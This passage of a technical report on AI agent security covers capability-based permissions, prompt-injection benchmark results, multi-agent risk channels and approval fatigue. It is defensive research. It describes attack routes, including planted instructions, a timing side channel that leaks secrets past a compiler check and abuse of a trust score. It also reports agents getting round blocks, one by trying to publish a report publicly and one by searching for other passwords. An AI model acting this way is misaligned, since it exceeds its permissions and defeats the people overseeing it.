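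Both theorems assume that all user input is trusted. That suits a personal assistant, but the shop's users are its customers, and one of them may be the attacker. Storing only the user's own messages has the same weakness, and it did well in the table because the simulated user was honest. For a business that serves the public, typed fields seem a better choice than relying on either theorem or storing only the user's messages.

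### What an agent loses without memory

In tests by Das and colleagues, removing memory lowered average usefulness from 99 to 18 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 99 to 14 percent for GPT-5-mini. Six of the seven task types were designed to require memory. An agent that got full marks on the seventh and failed the rest would score 1/7, or 14 percent, so the scores without memory mostly reflect the choice of tasks.

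Jiang and colleagues used the same task types with four other models. Each cell gives average usefulness, then attack success:

| Model | No memory | Searchable memory, no defence | PerMIT, with the model checking its own requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18%, 0% | 86%, 0% | 93%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17%, 0% | 99%, 20% | 83%, 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 7%, 0% | 68%, 80% | 91%, 0% |
| GLM-5 | 4%, 0% | 73%, 10% | 88%, 0% |

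PerMIT kept most of the benefit of memory, and for three models it did better than ordinary memory. Some of that improvement may come from its more thorough search of the memory store, which is unrelated to security. The zero attack success rates also call for some caution, because even a gate that approved every request let through no more than 10 percent of the attacks, and Jiang and colleagues had not yet tested attacks tuned to deceive the model at the gate.

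Memory shared among agents can help with difficult work. Jiang and colleagues let groups of up to 90 agents build a common store of advice on telecom support problems, then gave it to new agents. Scores on unfamiliar problems rose by 13.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.2 for Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5, which already scored about 96 percent, showed no measurable gain. A company could collect such advice, have staff review it, and give it to its agents as read-only notes. This would keep much of the benefit without letting agents write directly to memory that later sessions read.

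An operator can estimate its loss from running without persistent memory by the share of tasks that depend on earlier sessions. If 5 percent of the shop's emails refer to a previous conversation, the assistant will fail on at most 5 percent of emails for lack of notes. The actual share is probably lower, because the program can fetch the customer's open ticket along with the order. The ticket also persists between sessions, and a customer could have planted something in it, but the assistant will read it only when it is dealing with that customer again.

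## Permissions carried as unforgeable references

Many of the limits described so far rely on a program that compares the agent's request with a rule. For example, the model names an order, and the program checks whether the agent may refund it. Capability-based security combines the name and the permission in a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. An agent with no reference to an order therefore can't even request a refund on it. Like a door key, a capability works for whoever holds it.

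Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the idea in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper on running several users' programs on one computer. The operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each program, in memory the program cannot change. Each entry points to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and records what the program may do with it. The program refers to an object by its entry number and cannot forge new entries.

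Capabilities for language models need the same indirection. A model can write any text, so any reference it writes could be forged. The program around the model has to keep the real references and let the model use short names that refer to nothing outside the session.

### The confused deputy

Most software relies on ambient authority, meaning rights that a program can use merely because of the account it runs under. Norm Hardy described how this can go wrong in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that rented out computer time offered its customers a compiler. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had the right to write files there. The directory also held the billing file. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. Because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, the operating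 system let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler acted on two sets of rights, its own and the customer's, and a file name didn't indicate which set to use. Its programmers could have blocked the name of the billing file, but would then have had to identify every other file worth protecting. Under a capability system, the customer would have supplied a reference to the output file instead of a name, and a customer without access to the billing file couldn't have supplied a reference to it.

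A refund assistant that is allowed to refund any order is in the same position as the compiler. If a customer asks for a refund on a neighbour's order, the assistant may use the shop's authority to refund the order the customer named. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, considers every agent that acts for a chain of other parties a potential confused deputy. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because a stranger could choose the order by putting instructions on a web page that the assistant reads.

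### Granting, weakening and revoking

Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), developed the object-capability model, in which capabilities are ordinary references between a program's objects. An object can get a reference only by starting out with it, creating the thing it refers to, or receiving it from another object. Two unconnected groups of objects can therefore never gain access to each other, and a reviewer can work out how rights might spread by tracing which objects can reach which others.

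A holder can delegate only some of its permissions by creating a new object that accepts fewer requests and forwards them to the original. For example, the refund assistant could give its drafting sub-agent an object that only reports an order's status. The sub-agent could restrict this object further, but could not use it to issue refunds.

AgentCap, a system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, does this with signed tokens. Each token covers one action $a$ on one resource $r$, and has a number of permitted calls $b$, an expiry time $e$ and a number of further delegations $d$. A token $\tau'$ that an agent derives from $\tau$ must satisfy

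$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

Since $d$ falls at every step, a token with $d = 3$ can pass through at most three delegations. But the inequalities limit each derived token separately. An agent with one call left could create two tokens with one call each, so the system would also need to count those calls against the original token's limit, much as Muruaga's sub-agents inherit the record of the damage budget.

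To keep a capability revocable, its owner can hand out a forwarding object and keep a switch that turns it off. Turning it off cuts off the delegate and everyone the delegate shared it with. AgentCap's tokens expire quickly, after 30 seconds in its sample grant for sending money, and the gateway checks every link in the delegation chain for revocation.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. An anomaly, such as a refused call, multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. By default, the agent loses the right to change anything after two anomalies in a row, and the system isolates it after three. The sample grant for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so under the default settings a single anomaly would suspend the grant, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get it back. An attacker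 could therefore disrupt payments by occasionally provoking a refused call.

Like removing a tool, revocation does not erase what the agent has already read.

### Permission and authority

An agent's permissions are the actions the system allows it to take directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs, agents and people. The drafting sub-agent has no permission to issue refunds. But if the main assistant reads its drafts, a hostile instruction in a draft might cause the main assistant to issue a refund, so the sub-agent has some authority over refunds.

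Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write that communication between agents does not imply authority. In this report's terms, that is true only of permission. A reviewer can read a short go-between program and see which requests it will act on. If the go-between is a language model, it is safer to assume that the sender can get it to do anything the model has permission to do.

### Can a right leak?

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied how permissions spread. They represented a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can change the table if certain rights are present. For example, a command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that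 did not have it.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The commands can make the table simulate any computer program, with the right leaking exactly when the program finishes. An algorithm that detected every leak would therefore solve the halting problem, the same obstacle that Shi and colleagues found for predicting arbitrary agents. The proof doesn't rule out algorithms for restricted systems, including those in which each command makes only one elementary change.

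The take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder developed in the same period, is one such restricted system. It represents users, programs and objects as points in a graph, and rights as labelled arrows. There are only four rules:

- If $x$ has the take right over $z$, it can copy any right that $z$ has.
- If $x$ has the grant right over $z$, it can give $z$ any right that $x$ has.
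- Anyone can create a new object and hold any rights over it.
- Anyone can give up rights.

Suppose every point in the graph is an active user or program. Then $x$ can obtain a right over $y$ exactly when some point $s$ already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects $x$ to $s$. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. If $s$ has the take right over $x$ but $x$ has no right over $s$, the two can still pass a right from $s$ to $x$ as follows.

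1. $x$ creates an object $n$ and holds the take and grant rights over it.
2. $s$ copies from $x$ the right to grant to $n$.
3. $s$ gives $n$ its right over $y$.
4. $x$ takes that right from $n$.

Finding a leak then means searching the graph for a connecting chain, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The rule is more complicated if some points are passive objects, but the search still takes linear time. This analysis assumes that everyone involved cooperates, which is a sensible worst case for agents that an attacker might control. It covers only the transfer of rights, not an agent's influence over another agent that already has them.

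A proof about a model helps only if the software behaves like the model. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls access through capabilities. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Thomas Sewell and colleagues, 2011) gives a machine-checked proof that a program running on the kernel can change only what the access policy allows and cannot gain rights beyond that policy. This result covers the kernel's C code as well as the model, because it builds on an earlier proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C follow their specification.

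The integrity proof assumes that the hardware works as described, that the start-up code and hand-written assembly are correct, and that devices do not write to memory on their own. It also requires a policy that prevents mutually distrusting components from passing capabilities to each other. The 2011 version also assumed a correct C compiler, though later work checked the compiled code.

Such a kernel could confine the whole process that runs an agent. But it controls access to memory and connections, and cannot distinguish one customer's order from another's. If the process has an open connection to the payment service, the kernel will let it send any refund request, so software that tracks individual orders has to enforce the limit on refunds.

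### Checking a program before it runs

A filter that examines one tool call at a time can miss a leak that takes two permitted calls. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent write short programs in Scala, a general-purpose programming language. Their system, TACIT, runs each program only if the compiler finds no violation.

The compiler gives every value a type, which describes what kind of value it is. In the version of Scala that TACIT uses, the type also lists the capabilities that the value can reach. A function of type `String -> String` takes text, returns text and holds no capabilities. A function that can also write to a file called `out` has the type `String ->{out} String`.

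Secret text comes in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent's program can't open. The program can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the text and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. In simplified form, this program passes the check:

```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
val tidy = secret.map(s => s.trim)
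println(tidy)
```

The first line reads a secret key and leaves it in its wrapper. The second line's function removes spaces from the ends of the text, and `map` accepts it because it uses no capability. The third line shows the key on the user's screen but shows the agent only `Classified(****)`.

The compiler rejects the next program, in which `out` is an ordinary file that the agent may write to:

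```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
val copy = secret.map(s => { out.write(s); s })
```

This function writes the secret to the file and then returns it. The compiler infers its type as `String ->{out} String`, which does not match the `String -> String` that `map` requires. The program never starts, so it doesn't read the key. The agent receives the error message and can try something else.

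A sandbox limits which files and connections a program can use, so it would not catch a comparable leak to the agent's own model. The agent is allowed to read the private file and to contact its model in the cloud, and the leak occurs when it sends the file's contents to the model.

A TACIT agent can still do useful work with secrets. For example, it can send wrapped text to a second model on the operator's own machine and get back a wrapped summary. The second model has no tools and must not retain anything between requests. Access to ordinary files lasts only for a marked block of the program. The compiler rejects any result that would carry the file capability out of that block, so nobody has to revoke it.

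These guarantees depend on four trusted parts:

- the Scala compiler, including its capability tracking and a "safe mode" that forbids language features that could hide a capability
- the TACIT library, through which programs access files, the network and other programs
- the software that runs the compiled program
- the local model, if the operator uses one.

The design treats the agent's main model as a possible attacker, along with all the code it writes and all the outside text it reads.

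### How the compiled programs performed

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract the secrets, for 131 trials per model. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked any wrapped secrets, but when the secrets were ordinary text, Claude leaked them in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

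The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Claude completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper. Without it, Claude completed 83.3 percent, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack. MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with the wrapper and 88.3 percent without it. Claude resisted all 120 planted instructions even without the wrapper, so the comparison of leaks for that model depends on two malicious requests. The absence of leaks is mainly evidence that the software worked as designed.

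Writing programs instead of separate tool calls also did little to reduce performance in general. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, TACIT raised the success rates of three models by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent.

The results on AgentDojo were more mixed. TACIT's version of these tests wraps emails, chat messages and reviews, so the main model normally doesn't read the text that contains the attack. This stopped every attack but one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that recommended the attacker's choice. TACIT's task completion was compared with that of CaMeL, an earlier system that labels data and tracks the labels while a program runs. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9 percent of office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro,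 TACIT completed 64.3 percent of travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4 percent.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, extends the method to programs that call a model while running. A developer marks a place where the program needs a value, and the model writes code to produce it. The compiler then checks this code as if the developer had written it there, so the code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available at that place.

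Faulty code has no partial effect. In one example, the model writes code that would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return a sentence where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. An ordinary scripting language might have subtracted the 50 before it reached the error.

LACUNA seems harder for models to use than ordinary tool calls. On 392 customer service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 percent with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as on par, but a 14-point gap over so many tasks is probably not chance. Rejected code does no damage but also doesn't help the customer, and the compiler rejected 89 percent of the code that a smaller Gemini model wrote for telecom tasks.

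### Checking each call as it happens

Most agents issue tool calls instead of writing Scala, so other designs check permissions between the model and its tools. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope in *Authority Is Not a String*. It gives each agent in a team of coding agents its own permissions. They point out that it isn't a true object-capability system, because the model still refers to files by name and the host program looks up whether the agent may use them.

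Before the agents read any file, a model uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task will need. The host turns this prediction into a fixed ceiling. When one agent delegates work to another, the host drops any requested permission that exceeds the ceiling.

In the paper's example, a developer asks for some failing tests to be fixed. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted a test that prints an official-looking message with an instruction to put a new signing key in an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task has to allow edits to source files, because fixing the tests involves editing them. CapScope lets only the editing agent change files, so the agent that reads the message cannot act on it.

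Bouras and colleagues tried five small repairs with one model, qwen3.5-flash, and planted instructions in five kinds of place:

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

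The list of forbidden actions was almost useless because the attacks looked like normal maintenance. CapScope took more than twice as long as running without restrictions, partly because the model often repeated requests that the host had refused. Two of its seven failed repairs happened because the predicted ceiling left out the right to edit the code.

For each tool call, AgentCap's policy engine decides whether to issue a token, and a gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. The policy can also require that a sensitive argument come from a trusted source. If a payment's recipient appears only in a document the agent read, the engine refuses the token. If the user also named the recipient, the payment can go ahead.

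Before deployment, a separate program checks the policy for mistakes. For a customer service agent with eight capabilities, it examined all 28 pairs and found six that the policy prohibited. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other.

In the AgentDojo tests, GPT-4o completed 74.9 percent of tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.6 percent with Progent, whose automatically written policies often blocked legitimate arguments. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand after reading the descriptions of the test tasks. On InjecAgent, AgentCap lowered GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from 74.1 to 62.2 percent.

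### Proofs and measurements

The four systems differ in what supports their guarantees. Three of them ran AgentDojo, though not always with the same models.

| System | Where the check happens | What supports the guarantee | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | In the compiler, before the program runs | Machine-checked proofs for the core of the type system, but not yet for safe mode | AgentDojo: none with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with o4-mini-high |
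| LACUNA | In the compiler, at the point where a running program calls the model | The same compiler, and about 400 test programs | AgentDojo: 7 of 949 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high |
| CapScope | In the host program, before each tool call | An informal argument from three rules | Its own tests: 3 of 75 |
| AgentCap | In a policy engine and a gateway, at each tool call | Limits on delegated tokens, and 593 software tests | AgentDojo: 5.1% with GPT-4o (45.6% without AgentCap), none with GPT-5.4 (33.2% without) |

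*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the proofs behind Scala's capability tracking. It uses Lean 4 to verify that a small mathematical version of the language controls effects as intended. This is stronger evidence than any number of blocked attacks, but it applies only to the small version. Somebody still has to show that the full compiler and TACIT's library match it.

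Their paper also describes a mistake that such a proof can miss. Scala's standard library includes `Try`, which runs some code and stores either its result or the error it raised. The library's type for `Try` wrongly indicated that the stored value held no capabilities. The value could raise the error again later, which uses a capability. TACIT relies on `Try` to contain errors in agents' programs. This mistake involved only the right to raise errors, not access to files or networks, but a similar one in the type of a network function could leak a secret.

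### Harm that a valid capability allows

A capability limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still do harm through permitted actions. An assistant that holds a capability to email a customer can send that customer an insult. Some attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o under AgentCap required only a misleading reply, which involves no tool.

Grants can also be wider than the task needs. Bouras and colleagues attribute CapScope's three failures to two causes. Sometimes an agent received permission to write to a whole directory when it needed only one file. In other cases the planted text influenced the description of a subtask, and the host then granted a permission the attacker wanted. All three attacks came through a project instruction file that the agents load automatically.

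An agent can use a permitted program to do things the permission check doesn't cover. In CapScope's tests, an agent with permission to run `pytest`, a testing program, also runs whatever code the project's tests contain. TACIT has the same problem with outside commands. With either system, the operator also needs a sandbox.

Side channels leak information through something other than the normal output. In TACIT, an agent could pass `map` a function that finishes immediately if the first bit of a secret is 0 and takes five seconds if it is 1. The function holds no capability, so the compiler accepts it, and the agent learns the bit from the delay. About 53 runs, one for each bit, would reveal a 16-digit card number. An operator could make this harder by returning every result a fixed time after the run starts.

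### A capability for one order

For the refund assistant, the program that opens the customer's ticket can create a capability for one order, say order 4471. The capability has two functions, which report the order's status and refund an amount. The model receives it under the name "this order". Neither function accepts an order number, so the assistant cannot act on a customer's request to refund order 4472.

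The payment service already applies a cap and a running total to each order, and both cover the refund function, so opening a second session doesn't add another £50 to the allowance. The service has to check and update the total in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both use the same allowance. AgentCap's call budget could not replace the total because it limits the number of payments but not their size.

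If refunds are in whole pence, at most 5,000 different single refunds are possible on one order. An assistant that could choose among a million orders would have up to 5 billion options. The drafting sub-agent receives a weaker capability that lets it read only the order's status. Both this capability and the refund capability stop working when the session ends.

The shop gains less from this than a general assistant would, because its program already filled in the order number and checked the amount. The main benefit is that a programmer who later adds a sub-agent or tool doesn't have to remember to repeat the check, since the new part can't touch an order without receiving a reference to it. Access to the manager's logged-in browser would still defeat this protection, because the browser supplies ambient authority that no capability controls.

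The program that creates these capabilities needs the right to create one for any order. In a take-grant graph, an arrow connects it to the assistant, so the search shows that the assistant could obtain the right to refund every order if the program granted it. The shop has to rule this out by reviewing the program's code, which is feasible because the program is a few dozen lines of ordinary software and never reads the customer's email.

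## Risks that minimization moves or creates

A plant can reduce its stock of a dangerous chemical without making the public safer, because the risk may have moved elsewhere. Chemical engineers have collected examples of this, and the same can happen with AI agents.

### Smaller tanks and more trucks

The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) is about a West Virginia plant that used the gas released at Bhopal. It considers a plant that replaces a large storage tank with a smaller one. The smaller tank might not hold a rail car's load, so the chemical would have to come by truck. A rail car carries roughly ten times as much as a truck, so 20 deliveries a year would become about 200, all on public roads. This is an illustration and not a recorded accident, but the arithmetic is general:

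$$\text{yearly risk} = p_{\text{tank}} \, h_{\text{tank}} + n \, p_{\text{truck}} \, h_{\text{truck}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a release (per year for the tank, per trip for a truck), $h$ is the harm it would do and $n$ is the number of deliveries. Shrinking the tank lowers $h_{\text{tank}}$ and raises $n$, so the total can rise or fall. A spill on the road is also harder to handle, because the plant has gas detectors and staff who know its few chemicals well, while a local emergency crew may never have dealt with this one.

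Some substitutes for hazardous chemicals have created new hazards. Hendershot and Berger (2006), in *Inherently Safer Design and Chemical Plant Security and Safety*, mention chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that don't burn and have low immediate toxicity but later proved to damage the environment. PCBs, non-flammable fluids used in electrical transformers, turned out to be seriously toxic. Makers of brake cleaner switched from dichloromethane to n-hexane for environmental reasons, but n-hexane damages nerves. Some substitutions move the hazard to other people. Factories that replace the nerve poison acrylamide with N-vinyl formamide protect their own workers, but producing the substitute requires hydrogen cyanide, which exposes its makers to a hazard instead.

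Even using less of the same material can have a drawback. Hendershot described a small continuous reactor that replaced a large batch reactor, but also co-wrote a paper showing that the small one can be considered less safe when conditions change suddenly, such as when a feed pump loses power. This is presumably because a smaller volume can absorb less of a disturbance.

Engineers therefore compare whole systems. In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, to define inherently safer technology. Under its definition, a technology can be called safer only in comparison with another, for a specified set of hazards, location and population. Anyone choosing between technologies must consider "the entire life cycle, the full spectrum of hazards and risks", including any transfer of risk from one group of people to another.

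Limiting the refund assistant also moves or creates risks, as in the trucks example. When its narrow rules stop it from handling a request, the case goes to a member of staff, who can probably open any customer's record. An assistant that sees one record per session and keeps no notes also can't detect that thirty new accounts have reported lost parcels at the same address. The limits therefore make disclosure less likely but this kind of fraud harder to spot. The shop could run a separate program that looks for such patterns and can't issue refunds, but the safety analysis would then have to include that program.

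### How agents regain what each one lacks

Suppose the shop splits its assistant into two agents. The first reads customer records but can't send anything out, and the second sends mail but can't open records. Each lacks one of the three conditions for data theft. But the first agent has to tell the second what to write, so the shop gives them a shared notes file, and through that file the two together meet all three conditions. A hostile email could then lead the first agent to copy a customer's address into the notes with a request to forward it, and the second might do so.

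The number of such combinations grows quickly. If $k$ agents have four different tools each and every pair can communicate, they have $4k$ tools between them and up to

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

channels to analyse. Each channel connects four tools to four others, which makes 16 pairs of tools that no single agent holds.

| Agents | Tools in total | Channels | Pairs of tools within one agent | Pairs of tools split between agents |
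|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 160 |
| 10 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 720 |

Together, ten narrow agents have the same 40 tools and 780 possible tool pairs as the shop's original assistant, plus 45 channels between agents that the original didn't have. A reviewer who checks each agent separately sees only 60 of the 780 pairs, or less than 8 percent.

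Routing every message through one coordinating agent reduces the channels from 45 to 9, but text can still pass between any two agents through the coordinator. What each channel can carry matters more than the number of channels. If the reader can pass on only an order number and one of four delivery statuses, it has no field for an address or an instruction.

Splitting the work between agents can still help, because an attacker who takes over one then has to influence another. In the CapScope tests on coding agents, separate permissions kept attacks down. But the benefit depends on the channels between agents, which a review of permissions alone doesn't cover.

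### Finding the combinations at design time

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* offers a way to search for such combinations before anybody runs the agents. The designer first arranges the organization's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, teams and single files or services. The distance between two different resources is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the company as 0, and $F$ is a weight from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. Resources in different divisions have a base distance of 1/2, and resources in different teams of one division have a base distance of 1/8.

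The designer then draws an arrow from agent A to agent B if A can write something B can read, or if the two can message each other directly. The distance their actions span must also be at least $\theta$, a threshold the organization chooses. Direct messages always count in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still send back a result containing a hidden instruction.

Following the arrows shows everything each agent might bring about through the others. The design fails if any agent's reach exceeds a set distance, if an arrow is missing from a list of approved ones, or if the graph contains one of these patterns:

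- An agent influences another agent whose access it also approves.
- An agent influences the one that approves its own access.
- One agent influences another, and their combined reach includes two areas that the organization wants to keep apart.

The designer changes whatever failed, recalculates, and repeats the later steps whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change.

The evidence comes from a single invented company with ten agents and 18 resources. In one case, an agent seeking a release writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to allow it. Each agent's reach is 0.219, within the limit of 0.5, so a check on reach alone would pass both. The method flags the pair because the first agent can influence whether its release is approved. The example shows that the definitions work as intended on problems built to fit them. Nobody has reported how many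 real combinations the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

The example also leaves out the shop's problem. It contains no direct messages and no areas that must stay apart, so it does not test the third pattern. The formula for shared files may also miss the link between the shop's two agents. It measures the distance between what the first agent can write and what the second can read. If the reader writes only to the notes file and the mailer reads only from it, that distance is zero, and at the example's threshold of 0.219 no arrow appears. The calculation does not include customer records or outgoing mail.

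Setting $\theta$ to zero fixes this, because every meeting then produces an arrow. For ten agents that means at most 90 arrows, two for each channel, which a person can review. The shop would also have to declare that customer records and outgoing mail should be kept separate, because the method can't infer that. In a company with thousands of agents, a zero threshold would probably flag too much to be useful.

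### Approval by habit

Tight limits also change how people behave. An agent without a permission has to stop and ask for it, and a person who answers dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated engineering post, reports that users approved 93 percent of requests from the company's own coding agent. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure, but the post gives no sample size or period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent.

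A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they do read some things closely. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

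A better test is to show people something they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Even if developers refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

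People also grant broad permissions to avoid being asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python or similar program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that repeated approval requests had been pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks altogether.

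This is another way for a strict limit to leave agents with more access than a looser one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company allows its agents 4 tools out of 40, and people switch the limit off in 25 percent of sessions. The average number of available tools is

$$0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 40 = 13$$

If a company sets a limit of 8 tools and people switch the limit off in only 2 percent of sessions, the average is about 8.6 tools per session. The company can avoid this by preventing ordinary users from switching the limit off, but some of them would then do the work in another program that has no limit.

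Agents also look for ways around obstacles. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one of Anthropic's agents tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Another got a login error and began searching the machine's settings for other passwords it could use. In both cases the original restriction or fault was harmless, and the danger came from the alternatives the agent could still try.

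### What could replace the constant questions

Anthropic's remedy is a classifier, a second model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so persuasive excuses in the former and instructions planted in the latter can't influence it directly. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

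This remedy has had more testing than the others. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. People blocked only 6 that it had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. In an earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

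Anthropic makes the product and ran or commissioned these tests. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, tried invented attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the share that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent. A classifier is still an added safeguard, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Asking users to approve whole plans instead of single actions might also help, since users reject plans far more often. Nobody has tested whether people who approve only plans catch more of the dangerous ones. An agent can depart from its plan, so the program would have to restrict it to the approved steps.

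Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions instead. An agent starts with a small set and can borrow more within bounds set by its owner. Each loan expires, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions cost more. With suggested weights, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. The price also rises as the session nears a forbidden combination:

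$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{1}{1 - \phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. If three properties may not occur together, the multiplier is 1.5 after one of them and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third at any price.

The agent sees these prices when it plans, so it could choose a cheaper route or return a permission early. The budget limits how much it can borrow even if it ignores the prices. Owners would face fewer requests, and they could learn from repeated borrowing that the starting set is too small. The proposal is plausible, but Parkinson and colleagues present it as a research agenda and have not tested whether agents would respond to the prices or whether people would stop seeking workarounds.

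A staff member who approves about 20 refunds a day from the refund assistant has far fewer requests to read than Anthropic's testers did. The shop could also show the price paid, the parcel's status and the policy result beside each request, making it easier to judge than a shell command. It could measure the staff's attention by occasionally inserting a refund they should refuse.

### Narrow services or general agents

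Workarounds are one sign that people want agents with wider powers. People have long disagreed about whether narrow systems can satisfy that demand. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that broad competence doesn't require one broad agent. Developers could build many services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. He argued that a large enough collection, including services that help develop new ones, could do everything a general agent would do.

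Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only advises has to wait for a person to act, so a business that removes the wait gains an advantage over its competitors. His technical argument is that a system that can choose what to read, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time learns more than one that can't, so it should eventually give better advice too.

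Recent evidence provides some support for both sides. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who used a mode in which a classifier replaces approval requests completed about 25 percent more proposed code changes. This fits Branwen's argument about waiting, although the most productive teams may have adopted the mode first. The result also concerns freedom from approval more than breadth, because the agent is mainly a programming tool in both modes.

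A shorter list of tools can save money because it takes fewer tokens to read, but dividing work among restricted agents can be slow, as it was with CapScope. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, conclude that teams of agents bring specialization along with added cost and correlated failures. They cite comparisons using equal amounts of computing, which cast doubt on whether some teams did better because of their organization rather than because they used more computing.

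Correlated failure is a particular problem for Drexler's proposal, because he expected that developers could prevent AI systems from colluding by making them sufficiently different. If a company runs ten services on copies of one model, the same deceptive wording may work on all ten.

Zhu and Cai's strongest argument for narrow systems is that a coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through a website. They find that improvements in a system's choices and range of actions are often better documented than improvements in authorization, verification and recovery. Buyers notice a wider range of actions immediately, but may notice poor recovery only after an accident, so competition could favour wide powers even where they are less safe.

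None of this evidence settles the dispute. Settling it would require testing narrow and general designs on the same tasks with the same computing budget, and measuring harm as well as completed work. The shop can choose a narrow design without waiting for those tests because most of its refund requests follow a few patterns, but the choice is harder for a company whose work changes every day.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

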